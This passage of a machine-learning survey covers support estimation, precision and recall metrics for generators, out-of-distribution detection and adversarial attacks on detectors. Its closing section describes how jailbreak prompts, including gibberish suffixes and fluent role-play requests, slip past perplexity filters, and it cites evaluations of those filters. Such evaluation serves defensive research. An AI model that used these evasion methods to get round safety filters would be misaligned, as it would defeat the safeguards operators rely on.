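Since $h$ is a ratio of two densities, it doesn't depend on the coordinates, which partly answers Le Lan and Dinh's objection. It still depends on the choice of $\mu$, which most methods implicitly take to be uniform. For raw photographs, samples from a uniform $\mu$ look like static, and a classifier can learn to tell photographs from static perfectly without learning to reject photographs of house numbers.

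Skipping density estimation gave little advantage in their experiments. One test used 11,664 hourly records of a computer's network traffic, each with 12 features, and a uniform reference. A support vector machine trained to separate data from reference points did almost exactly as well as a mixture of Gaussians fitted by maximum likelihood, and both did much better than the one-class machine. The comparison may be unfair to the one-class machine, which doesn't use a reference. On artificial data that were nearly Gaussian, the density models did best. So Vapnik's principle is a reason to expect an advantage from skipping the density, but in a dozen dimensions a density model of roughly the right form can make up for that advantage.

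### Precision and recall of a generator

Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and $Q$ that of a generator's images. Their supports give two measures of the generator. *Precision* is the probability that a generated image lies in the support of $P$, and *recall* is the probability that a real image lies in the support of $Q$. A generator that always produces the same perfect image of a dog has a precision of 1 and a recall of practically 0.

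Neither support is known, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimated both with balls in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019):

1. Pass the real and the generated images through a pretrained network and keep the feature vectors.
2. Around each real vector, draw a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, usually with $k = 3$. Do the same for the generated vectors among themselves.
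3. Precision is the share of generated vectors that fall inside at least one real ball. Recall is the share of real vectors that fall inside at least one generated ball.

This is the estimator of Devroye and Wise with a radius that adapts to the local density of samples. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried two feature spaces, and the one that depends less on the exact spatial arrangement of an image worked considerably better, presumably because a limited sample rarely includes two images with nearly the same arrangement.

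The adaptive radius makes the balls around outliers too large. Suppose the real data lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, with $k = 1$. The first four balls have radius 1, but the ball around 10 has radius 7 and reaches from 3 to 17, so a generated point at 16 counts as realistic. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, reported this weakness and also found that the metrics can fail to detect a match between two identical distributions.

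Recall can be even more misleading. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator with only two outputs, the two training images that lie farthest apart. Both are real, so precision is 1. With $k = 1$, the ball around each output has a radius equal to the distance between them. No two training images are farther apart, so both balls contain every training image. They also contain almost every test image, so recall is close to 1.

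The error arises because the generated samples set the size of the balls. *VideoMDM* (2026), a paper on generating human motion, observes that this rewards exaggerated diversity. The paper instead counts a real example as covered only if some generated one lies closer than the real example's $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Under that rule, the two-image generator covers only the few real images that have one of its two outputs as a near neighbour. The *coverage* metric of Naeem and colleagues uses the same rule.

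Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *TopP&R*, replaced the balls with a level set. They randomly project the features to a lower dimension and fit a Parzen-window density to each set of images. They then resample the data to find a threshold $c$ that the density estimate's largest error rarely exceeds. The estimated support is the region where the estimated density is above $c$, and so clearly distinguishable from zero, which usually excludes lone outliers. "Top" stands for topological, because the same threshold separates lasting features of the data's shape, such as clusters and loops, from accidental ones. They proved that the resulting precision and recall approach the true values even if an adversary replaces about $1/\sqrt n$ of the images, which is 100 out of 10,000. The proof relies on the density estimate and doesn't work for nearest-neighbour balls. The most robust of these support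 estimates is therefore itself a density estimate, though in few dimensions.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six precision-like and six recall-like metrics in 14 artificial settings where the right behaviour is known. Each metric faced 30 pass-or-fail tests. No precision-like metric passed more than 18, and no recall-like metric passed more than 13. They left out TopP&R because one evaluation on 1,000 points in the plane didn't finish within 30 minutes, while four of the other metrics together took under a tenth of a second.

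One of their experiments shows how dimension affects these metrics. Two cubes with sides of length 1 overlap in 20% of their volume, so precision and recall should both be 0.2. In two dimensions the cubes share 45% of each side and are easy to tell apart. In 64 dimensions they must share $0.2^{1/64}$, or 97.5%, of each side. The cubes' centers are then only 0.2 apart, while two random points in the same cube are typically 3.3 apart. Although 80% of each cube's points lie outside the overlap, balls around the points of one cube reach far into the other, and no metric came close to 0.2.

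Every metric also missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Their scale is unreliable too. One metric that should be about 1 for a perfect generator rose to about 200 for some bad ones. Räisä and colleagues conclude that we can't use these metrics to judge whether a model is good in absolute terms. They accept that an imperfect metric can still be useful for comparing models, as long as none of its known failures applies to the data.

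### Counting outputs by their duplicates

We can learn something about a generator's coverage without estimating any region. In a room of 23 people, two share a birthday about half the time, because there are only 365 or so birthdays. If a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, a batch of $m$ samples contains a duplicate with probability of about

$$1 - e^{-m^2/2N}$$

Setting this to one half gives $N = m^2/(2\ln 2)$. If half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate, there are about 115,000 outputs.

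Arora and Zhang (2017) turned this into a test in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, and published it the following year with Risteski. They draw a batch, have a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and check those pairs by eye for duplicates. The program may miss some duplicates, so the estimate of $N$ errs on the high side.

The test can be misleading when a generator produces some outputs much more often than others. If one image takes 10% of the probability and the rest spreads over billions of others, a batch of 20 contains that image at least twice about 61% of the time, so duplicates are common even though the support is huge. The test therefore bounds the number of outputs that share most of the probability evenly, not the number of possible outputs. Arora and Zhang point out that such a lopsided generator would also be a failure.

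They suspected on theoretical grounds that GAN training could look successful while the generator covered very little, because a discriminator of limited size can't distinguish the true distribution from one with a fairly small number of outputs. The table gives their batch sizes and the number of outputs the formula implies.

| Network | Trained on | Batch with a duplicate half the time | Equally likely outputs |
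|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | CelebA faces | 400 | 115,000 |
| ALI | CelebA faces | 1,000 | 720,000 |
| Stacked GAN | CIFAR-10 cars | 50 | 1,800 |
| Stacked GAN | CIFAR-10 ships | 500 | 180,000 |

CelebA has about 200,000 images, so DCGAN's outputs were less varied than its training set. The duplicates weren't copies of training images, which rules out simple memorisation. The estimated number of distinct outputs grew roughly in proportion to the size of DCGAN's discriminator, then levelled off. Samples from a VAE were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

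These numbers are for the adversarial networks of 2017. There is reason to expect wider coverage from current diffusion models, because their loss includes every training image. Leaving out one kind of image would raise that loss, whereas a GAN's generator gets feedback only on the images it draws. But counting duplicates can't confirm wide coverage. If a batch of a million images contains no duplicates, the generator probably has more than about 170 billion equally likely outputs. For the roughly $10^{5180}$ ImageNet-like greyscale photographs that Guth and colleagues estimated, a birthday test would need a batch of about $10^{2590}$ images.

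Estimating the size of a support takes far fewer samples with an evaluator, which gives the probability of each sample. *Support Size Estimation* (Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel, 2022) reviews how many draws are needed when the support lies inside a set of $n$ possible outcomes and the error may be at most $\epsilon n$. Samples alone require on the order of $(n/\log n)\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ draws, but if each sample comes with its probability, on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ is enough. This is because the average of one over the probability equals the size of the support. For the loaded die from the opening section, which lands on six 90% of the time and on each other number 2% of the time, the average is $0.9/0.9 + 5 \times 0.02/0.02 = 6$. For a million possible outcomes and an error of 1%, leaving out constants, the estimate takes about 1.5 million draws from samples alone and 10,000 with probabilities.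 Most image generators don't allow this saving, since GANs have no evaluator and the common diffusion objective gives only a bound on the probability.

Realistic samples are therefore evidence that a generator stays inside the support of its data (precision), which the previous section's theorem on score errors also leads us to expect, but they give very little evidence about how much of the support it covers (recall). A person who views 64 faces from the DCGAN sees a duplicate less than 2% of the time and would not notice anything missing. A detector that accepted only what resembles this generator's output might reject many genuine faces.

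### Detectors in pretrained feature spaces

Some of the most accurate detectors of 2026 return to the classical estimators and apply them to features instead of pixels. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, reduce each image to two numbers. They add noise at many levels, run a diffusion model that was trained only on faces, and record the total squared size of its noise predictions and how much these change from one level to the next. About 100 reference images then represent the familiar source. The score of an input with features $f$ is a soft version of the distance to the nearest reference $f_i$:

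$$s(f) = -T\ln\sum_i e^{-\|f - f_i\|/T}$$

As $T$ goes to zero, this becomes the distance to the nearest example, and a threshold on it gives Devroye and Wise's union of balls. A hundred examples can be enough because the balls are two-dimensional. The method's AUROC averaged 0.937 over 12 pairs of datasets but was only 0.547 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

They argue that foreign images always have larger noise predictions. This is false for the Gaussian example used earlier, where foreign inputs with a smaller spread have smaller noise predictions. The detector doesn't depend on the claim, because it flags features that are far from the references in any direction.

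*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses features from DINOv3, an image network that learns from unlabelled pictures and can't generate images. The paper's simplest detector computes the mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features of familiar inputs, and scores a new input with features $z$ by its *Mahalanobis distance*, $(z-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)$. The region it accepts is a single ellipsoid in feature space.

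Their other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the same features. It divides the squared length of the learned score by the score's curvature (the negative of the sum of its derivatives), a ratio close to 1 for typical samples of a standard Gaussian. It then flags inputs whose ratio is unusual among familiar data. An earlier detector, SCOPED, uses the same ratio on pixels, so comparing the two shows the effect of switching from pixels to features. Each average below covers six pairs, with CIFAR-10 or CelebA as the familiar set.

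| Detector | Input | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood bound | Pixels | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.482 |
| SCOPED | Pixels | 0.814 | 0.477 | 0.852 |
| ReSCOPED | Large DINOv3 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.988 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Small DINOv3 | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Large DINOv3 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 |

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the foreign one, ReSCOPED scored 0.943, compared with 0.657 for the best pixel-based diffusion detector in the previous section. All images were first shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged, so differences in resolution can't explain the scores.

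A harder test was to distinguish 200 ImageNet classes from two collections of similar-looking photographs of other objects. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.714 and 0.700 with the small network, and 0.865 and 0.908 with the large one. The average difference between the two detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small network to 0.037 with the medium one and 0.005 with the large one, so with good enough features, an ellipsoid did about as well as a learned generative model of the features.

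So a system can recognise the support of a dataset very well without being able to generate any examples from it. It needs a representation in which the familiar data occupy a compact region and other things fall outside. As with the EfficientNet features earlier, that representation comes from pretraining on many more pictures, some of which may well resemble the foreign images. The comparison with a pixel model trained on CIFAR-10 alone therefore partly reflects the difference in training data.

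Generative training can also produce such a representation. Barkley and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to the averaged hidden states of Qwen3, a language model that generates text, to detect requests to a digital assistant that fell outside its known topics. The AUROC was 0.856 with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.903 with the 4-billion one, compared with 0.791 for BERT, an older model that isn't built to generate text. BERT did better on a second benchmark, which compares text from different sources, scoring 0.965 against 0.951 for the larger Qwen3.

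The same distance can be used to score generated images one at a time. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that draw cells of a requested type after a requested genetic perturbation, including combinations that nobody has photographed. Its score is the sum of an image's Mahalanobis distance from all real images and a measure of whether the image is closer to the requested cell type and perturbation than to the alternatives. The second term is needed because an image can lie well inside the support of real cell images and still show the wrong kind of cell.

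The features matter here too, and the score failed with one network whose representation had collapsed so that it hardly distinguished between images. Better features can't make up for missing data, though. Demirel and colleagues prove that if a combination has no real images, then without further assumptions no score based on the other real images can be used to establish that a generated image is faithful to that combination, because the observed data are consistent with different true distributions for it.

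## Detection when an adversary chooses the input

Detectors built on pretrained features reach an AUROC of 0.99 on some pairs of datasets, but an AUROC averages over random foreign inputs. An average is the right measure when foreign inputs turn up by accident, as when a medical scanner meets a rare disease. It is the wrong one when somebody is looking for an input that the detector will accept. Suppose a detector rejects 99% of foreign inputs. An attacker who submits 300 of them at random gets at least one through with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, about 95%, and for many purposes one is enough. An attacker who can study the detector needs fewer tries. So what matters is the worst input within the attacker's reach. (The theorem that every detector has some foreign source on which it does no better than chance makes a similar point about whole sources.)

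Most research on detecting inputs chosen by an adversary concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An *adaptive* attack also takes the defence into account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-tested ten detection methods and found that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in place.

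### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can fool

Generative models looked promising for detecting attacks because an attack might move an image out of the region where real images lie, which would lower its density. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) studies classifiers that learn a separate density for each class, choose the class by Bayes' rule, and reject inputs whose total density is too low. It constructs a case in which such a model is almost exact, yet an attacker still succeeds on nearly half of all inputs.

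In one instance of their construction, inputs have 3,072 values and the two classes are equally common. Class 0 inputs nearly always fall in a thin shell between distances 1 and 1.1 from the origin, but one in 100,000 falls in the ball inside the shell. Class 1 inputs nearly always fall between distances 2 and 3, but one in a billion falls in that ball. The odds that an input in the ball belongs to class 0 are therefore 10,000 to 1.

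The model is exact for class 1. For class 0 it spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the shell together. The ball makes up only about one part in $10^{127}$ of that volume, so the model is wrong only about a very rare event, and its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.0014 nats. But inside the ball it favours class 1 with odds of about $10^{118}$ to 1. An attacker can take almost any input of class 0 and move it inwards by at most 0.1. Its true class is still 0, the model now assigns it to class 1, and its density has gone up, so Bishop's rule accepts it. A perfect support detector would accept it too, since the ball belongs to the true support. (A typicality test would flag it, because the density is far too high. The construction rules out a guarantee for density thresholds, not for every use of the model.)

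Fetaya and colleagues attacked class-conditional versions of Glow, trying to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. On CIFAR-10, an attack that uses the model's gradients succeeded on only 3% to 6% of images, while one that uses only the model's decisions succeeded on all of them. Testing with the gradient attack alone would have made the CIFAR-10 detector look effective. On MNIST, the gradient attack succeeded on 14% to 17% of images and the decision-based attack on none.

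To find out why CIFAR-10 was so much worse, they overlaid pairs of photographs from different classes to make blends. Every blend passed the detector, even though its threshold rejected 21% of real test photographs. The blends had a slightly higher average density than the originals. With MNIST digits, only 0.5% of pairs had all their blends pass. When they pasted the digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds, the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly but accepted blends, as the CIFAR-10 model had. So the failure comes from how complicated the images are, not from how hard they are to classify.

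The class also has very little influence on the density. With ten classes, a log-density difference of 14 nats between the right class and each of the others is enough for 99.999% confidence, but log-density varies by far more than that from one photograph to another. A photograph paired with the wrong label therefore doesn't look like an outlier.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

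*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that rejecting an attacked image is not much easier than labelling it correctly. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a genuine input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects. Any detector that fails this test on a share $\beta$ of genuine inputs can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and that fails the same test at distance $\epsilon/2$ on at most a share $\beta$ of them.

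The classifier handles a possibly attacked input $\hat x$ in two steps:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

Suppose the attacker started from $x$ and moved it by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat x$. The search always finds a point, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, and so at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label is correct.

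Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. The converse of the theorem also holds. We can turn a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within $\epsilon/2$.

Nobody can run the search in practice, because it requires solving a very hard optimisation problem for each input. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence so far suggests that a shortage of data, rather than computing time, limits robust classifiers. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, missed 19% of attacks at distance 4 and raised false alarms on 20% of genuine images. Even if these errors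 never overlap, the detector is robust on at least 56% of images, which implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy under attack at distance 2. The best known classifier reached 10%. The results claimed for 12 of the 14 defences he examined implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art, mostly because the designers had tested their defences only against fixed attacks. He left out defences with only a published AUROC, since no useful bound follows from it.

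A support detector gives no labels, but combined with an ordinary classifier it becomes a detector in Tramèr's sense. So if we ignore computing time, claiming that a generative model can flag every small change that fools a classifier implies that a classifier can be robust at half the distance. The theorem doesn't cover house numbers or other inputs that are far from all the familiar data. An attack that gets past a support detector doesn't prove that the detector made a mistake, because the attacked input may really lie in the support, as in the example with the ball. In that case the fault is in the classifier.

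### Diffusion models under adaptive tests

*Diffusion purification* resembles Tramèr's search but takes less compute. It adds noise to an input, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. If the attack pushed the image off the support, denoising should bring it back.

*ADBM* (2024) found that the adaptive tests behind the strong early results were insufficient. In a fuller test of the purifier DiffPure, accuracy was 90.49% on clean images and 45.83% on attacked ones. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traced much of the remaining robustness to the random noise, which makes it hard for an attacker to find an effective direction. An attack that took the noise into account showed that purification did not remove the attacker's changes.

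Standard purifiers do worse in the newest results. *TARO* (2026) tested them on CIFAR-10 with DiffBreak, an attack whose changes stay close to the statistics of natural images, so a denoiser tends not to remove them. DiffPure and a one-step version both fell to 0.0% accuracy, while TARO's own method and one other remained substantially more robust. DiffBreak doesn't obey the usual limit on the size of the change, so this figure isn't comparable with the 45.83%. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive models on the main robustness benchmark rely on *adversarial training*, training on attacked images. Diffusion models help in this training by supplying extra images and features instead of filtering inputs.

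A diffusion model can also act as the classifier itself. It estimates how probable the image is given each candidate label, then picks the label that makes the image most probable. Factors common to all the labels cancel out in this comparison, including much of the low-level structure that misleads a plain density test. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) built such a classifier from Stable Diffusion and reported exceptional robustness on CIFAR-10, including against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. But this estimate also involves random noise, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that randomness makes robustness very difficult to evaluate.

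Other kinds of generative classifier do not share all of this advantage. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) compared a diffusion classifier with one based on a normalizing flow and one based on an autoregressive model. Only the diffusion classifier was unusually good at recognising sketches after training on photographs, so the robustness probably comes from training the network to remove noise rather than from modelling the distribution. The sketches only tested a change of source, though, since nobody had tuned them to fool the classifier.

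Other recent detectors also lose much of their accuracy under attack. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) attacked a detector of AI-generated images that had 99.89% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 0% under three of six attacks and to at most 16.85% under the others. Standard adversarial training made it far more stable, but only by reducing its clean accuracy to 50.63%, about the same as guessing. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found a similar weakness in detectors that recognise a diffusion model's images by how well the model can reconstruct them. These detectors come close to testing whether an image lies in the support of the generator's output, and an attacker who knows the detector and the model can defeat them.

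Anomaly and OOD detectors are usually evaluated by their AUROC after an attack on each input. An attack can make foreign inputs look familiar or familiar ones look foreign, and *HALO* (2025) notes that robustness to one kind of attack often does not carry over to another. *RODEO* (2025), an outlier detector trained to withstand attacks, averaged an AUROC of 0.874 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.693 under the strongest attack. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), the AUROC on photographs of defective industrial products fell from 0.977 to 0.671 under a fully adaptive attack, even with the defence in place.

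Researchers have begun to report the worst result as well as the average. *TriScore* (2026) never scored below 0.62 at detecting attacked images across four networks, while every rival scored below 0.62 on at least one network. But the attacks targeted the classifier and not TriScore itself, so an attacker who knows the detector could push its score lower.

### Filtering prompts by perplexity

Every day, chatbot operators face adversaries who use *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Automated searches produce some jailbreaks by appending near-gibberish strings to a request. A language model assigns these strings very low probability, so operators can filter prompts by their probability, which is Bishop's rule applied to text.

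The filter computes the prompt's perplexity, which is the geometric mean of one over each token's probability. If the model gives the tokens of a four-token prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10. A threshold of 1,000 rejects prompts whose token probabilities have a geometric mean below 1/1,000.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of prompts under GPT-2. Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones and those with code, mathematics or languages other than English. They therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of 23 human-written jailbreaks.

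Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested one filter on whole prompts and another on short windows of text. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library in use today, contains similar rules. Its documentation, under *Jailbreak Protection*, describes one rule that checks the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end, and another that divides the prompt's length by its perplexity. The filters were tested on different ordinary prompts, so their false-alarm rates are only roughly comparable.

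| Filter | Attacks tested | Caught | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | Machine-made | At least 99% | 6.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, windows | Machine-made | Practically all | 8.9% |
| NVIDIA, beginning and end | Machine-made | 49 of 50 | 0.04% |
| NVIDIA, length over perplexity | Mixed collection | 31.2% | 7.4% |

NVIDIA's threshold necessarily catches 49 of the 50 attacks, because it was set at the second-lowest perplexity among those same attacks. Unlike the other rules, the length rule flags long prompts with *low* perplexity, since many jailbreaks that people write are long and fluent. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, this rule flags roughly 250 ordinary prompts for every jailbreak it catches.

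Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter. The plain filter let almost everything through, while the best variant of the attack got past the windowed filter 32% of the time. They attribute this resistance to the search methods available for text in 2023, which were weak and needed a lot of computation, so better methods could reduce it.

But an attacker doesn't need a better search method, because a harmful request in plain English is already fluent. Jain and colleagues set their threshold so that every such request in a standard collection passed. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios, that had not been tuned to evade the filter. They ran them against six current open-weight models with five filter thresholds. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000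 runs, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed it. The jailbreaks were at least as probable as ordinary prompts, so no threshold could have caught them without rejecting most ordinary prompts.

People write about crime, weapons and poisons in good English, so text on these subjects is well inside the support of the training data. A language model correctly assigns it high probability, and a better model would often give it a lower perplexity. Text in a rare language or a fragment of code is improbable but harmless. Hallucinations are hard to detect for a similar reason, since false statements can also be probable. The density of ordinary prompts doesn't show which prompts are unwanted, so a better filter also needs information about the unwanted ones, such as labelled examples.
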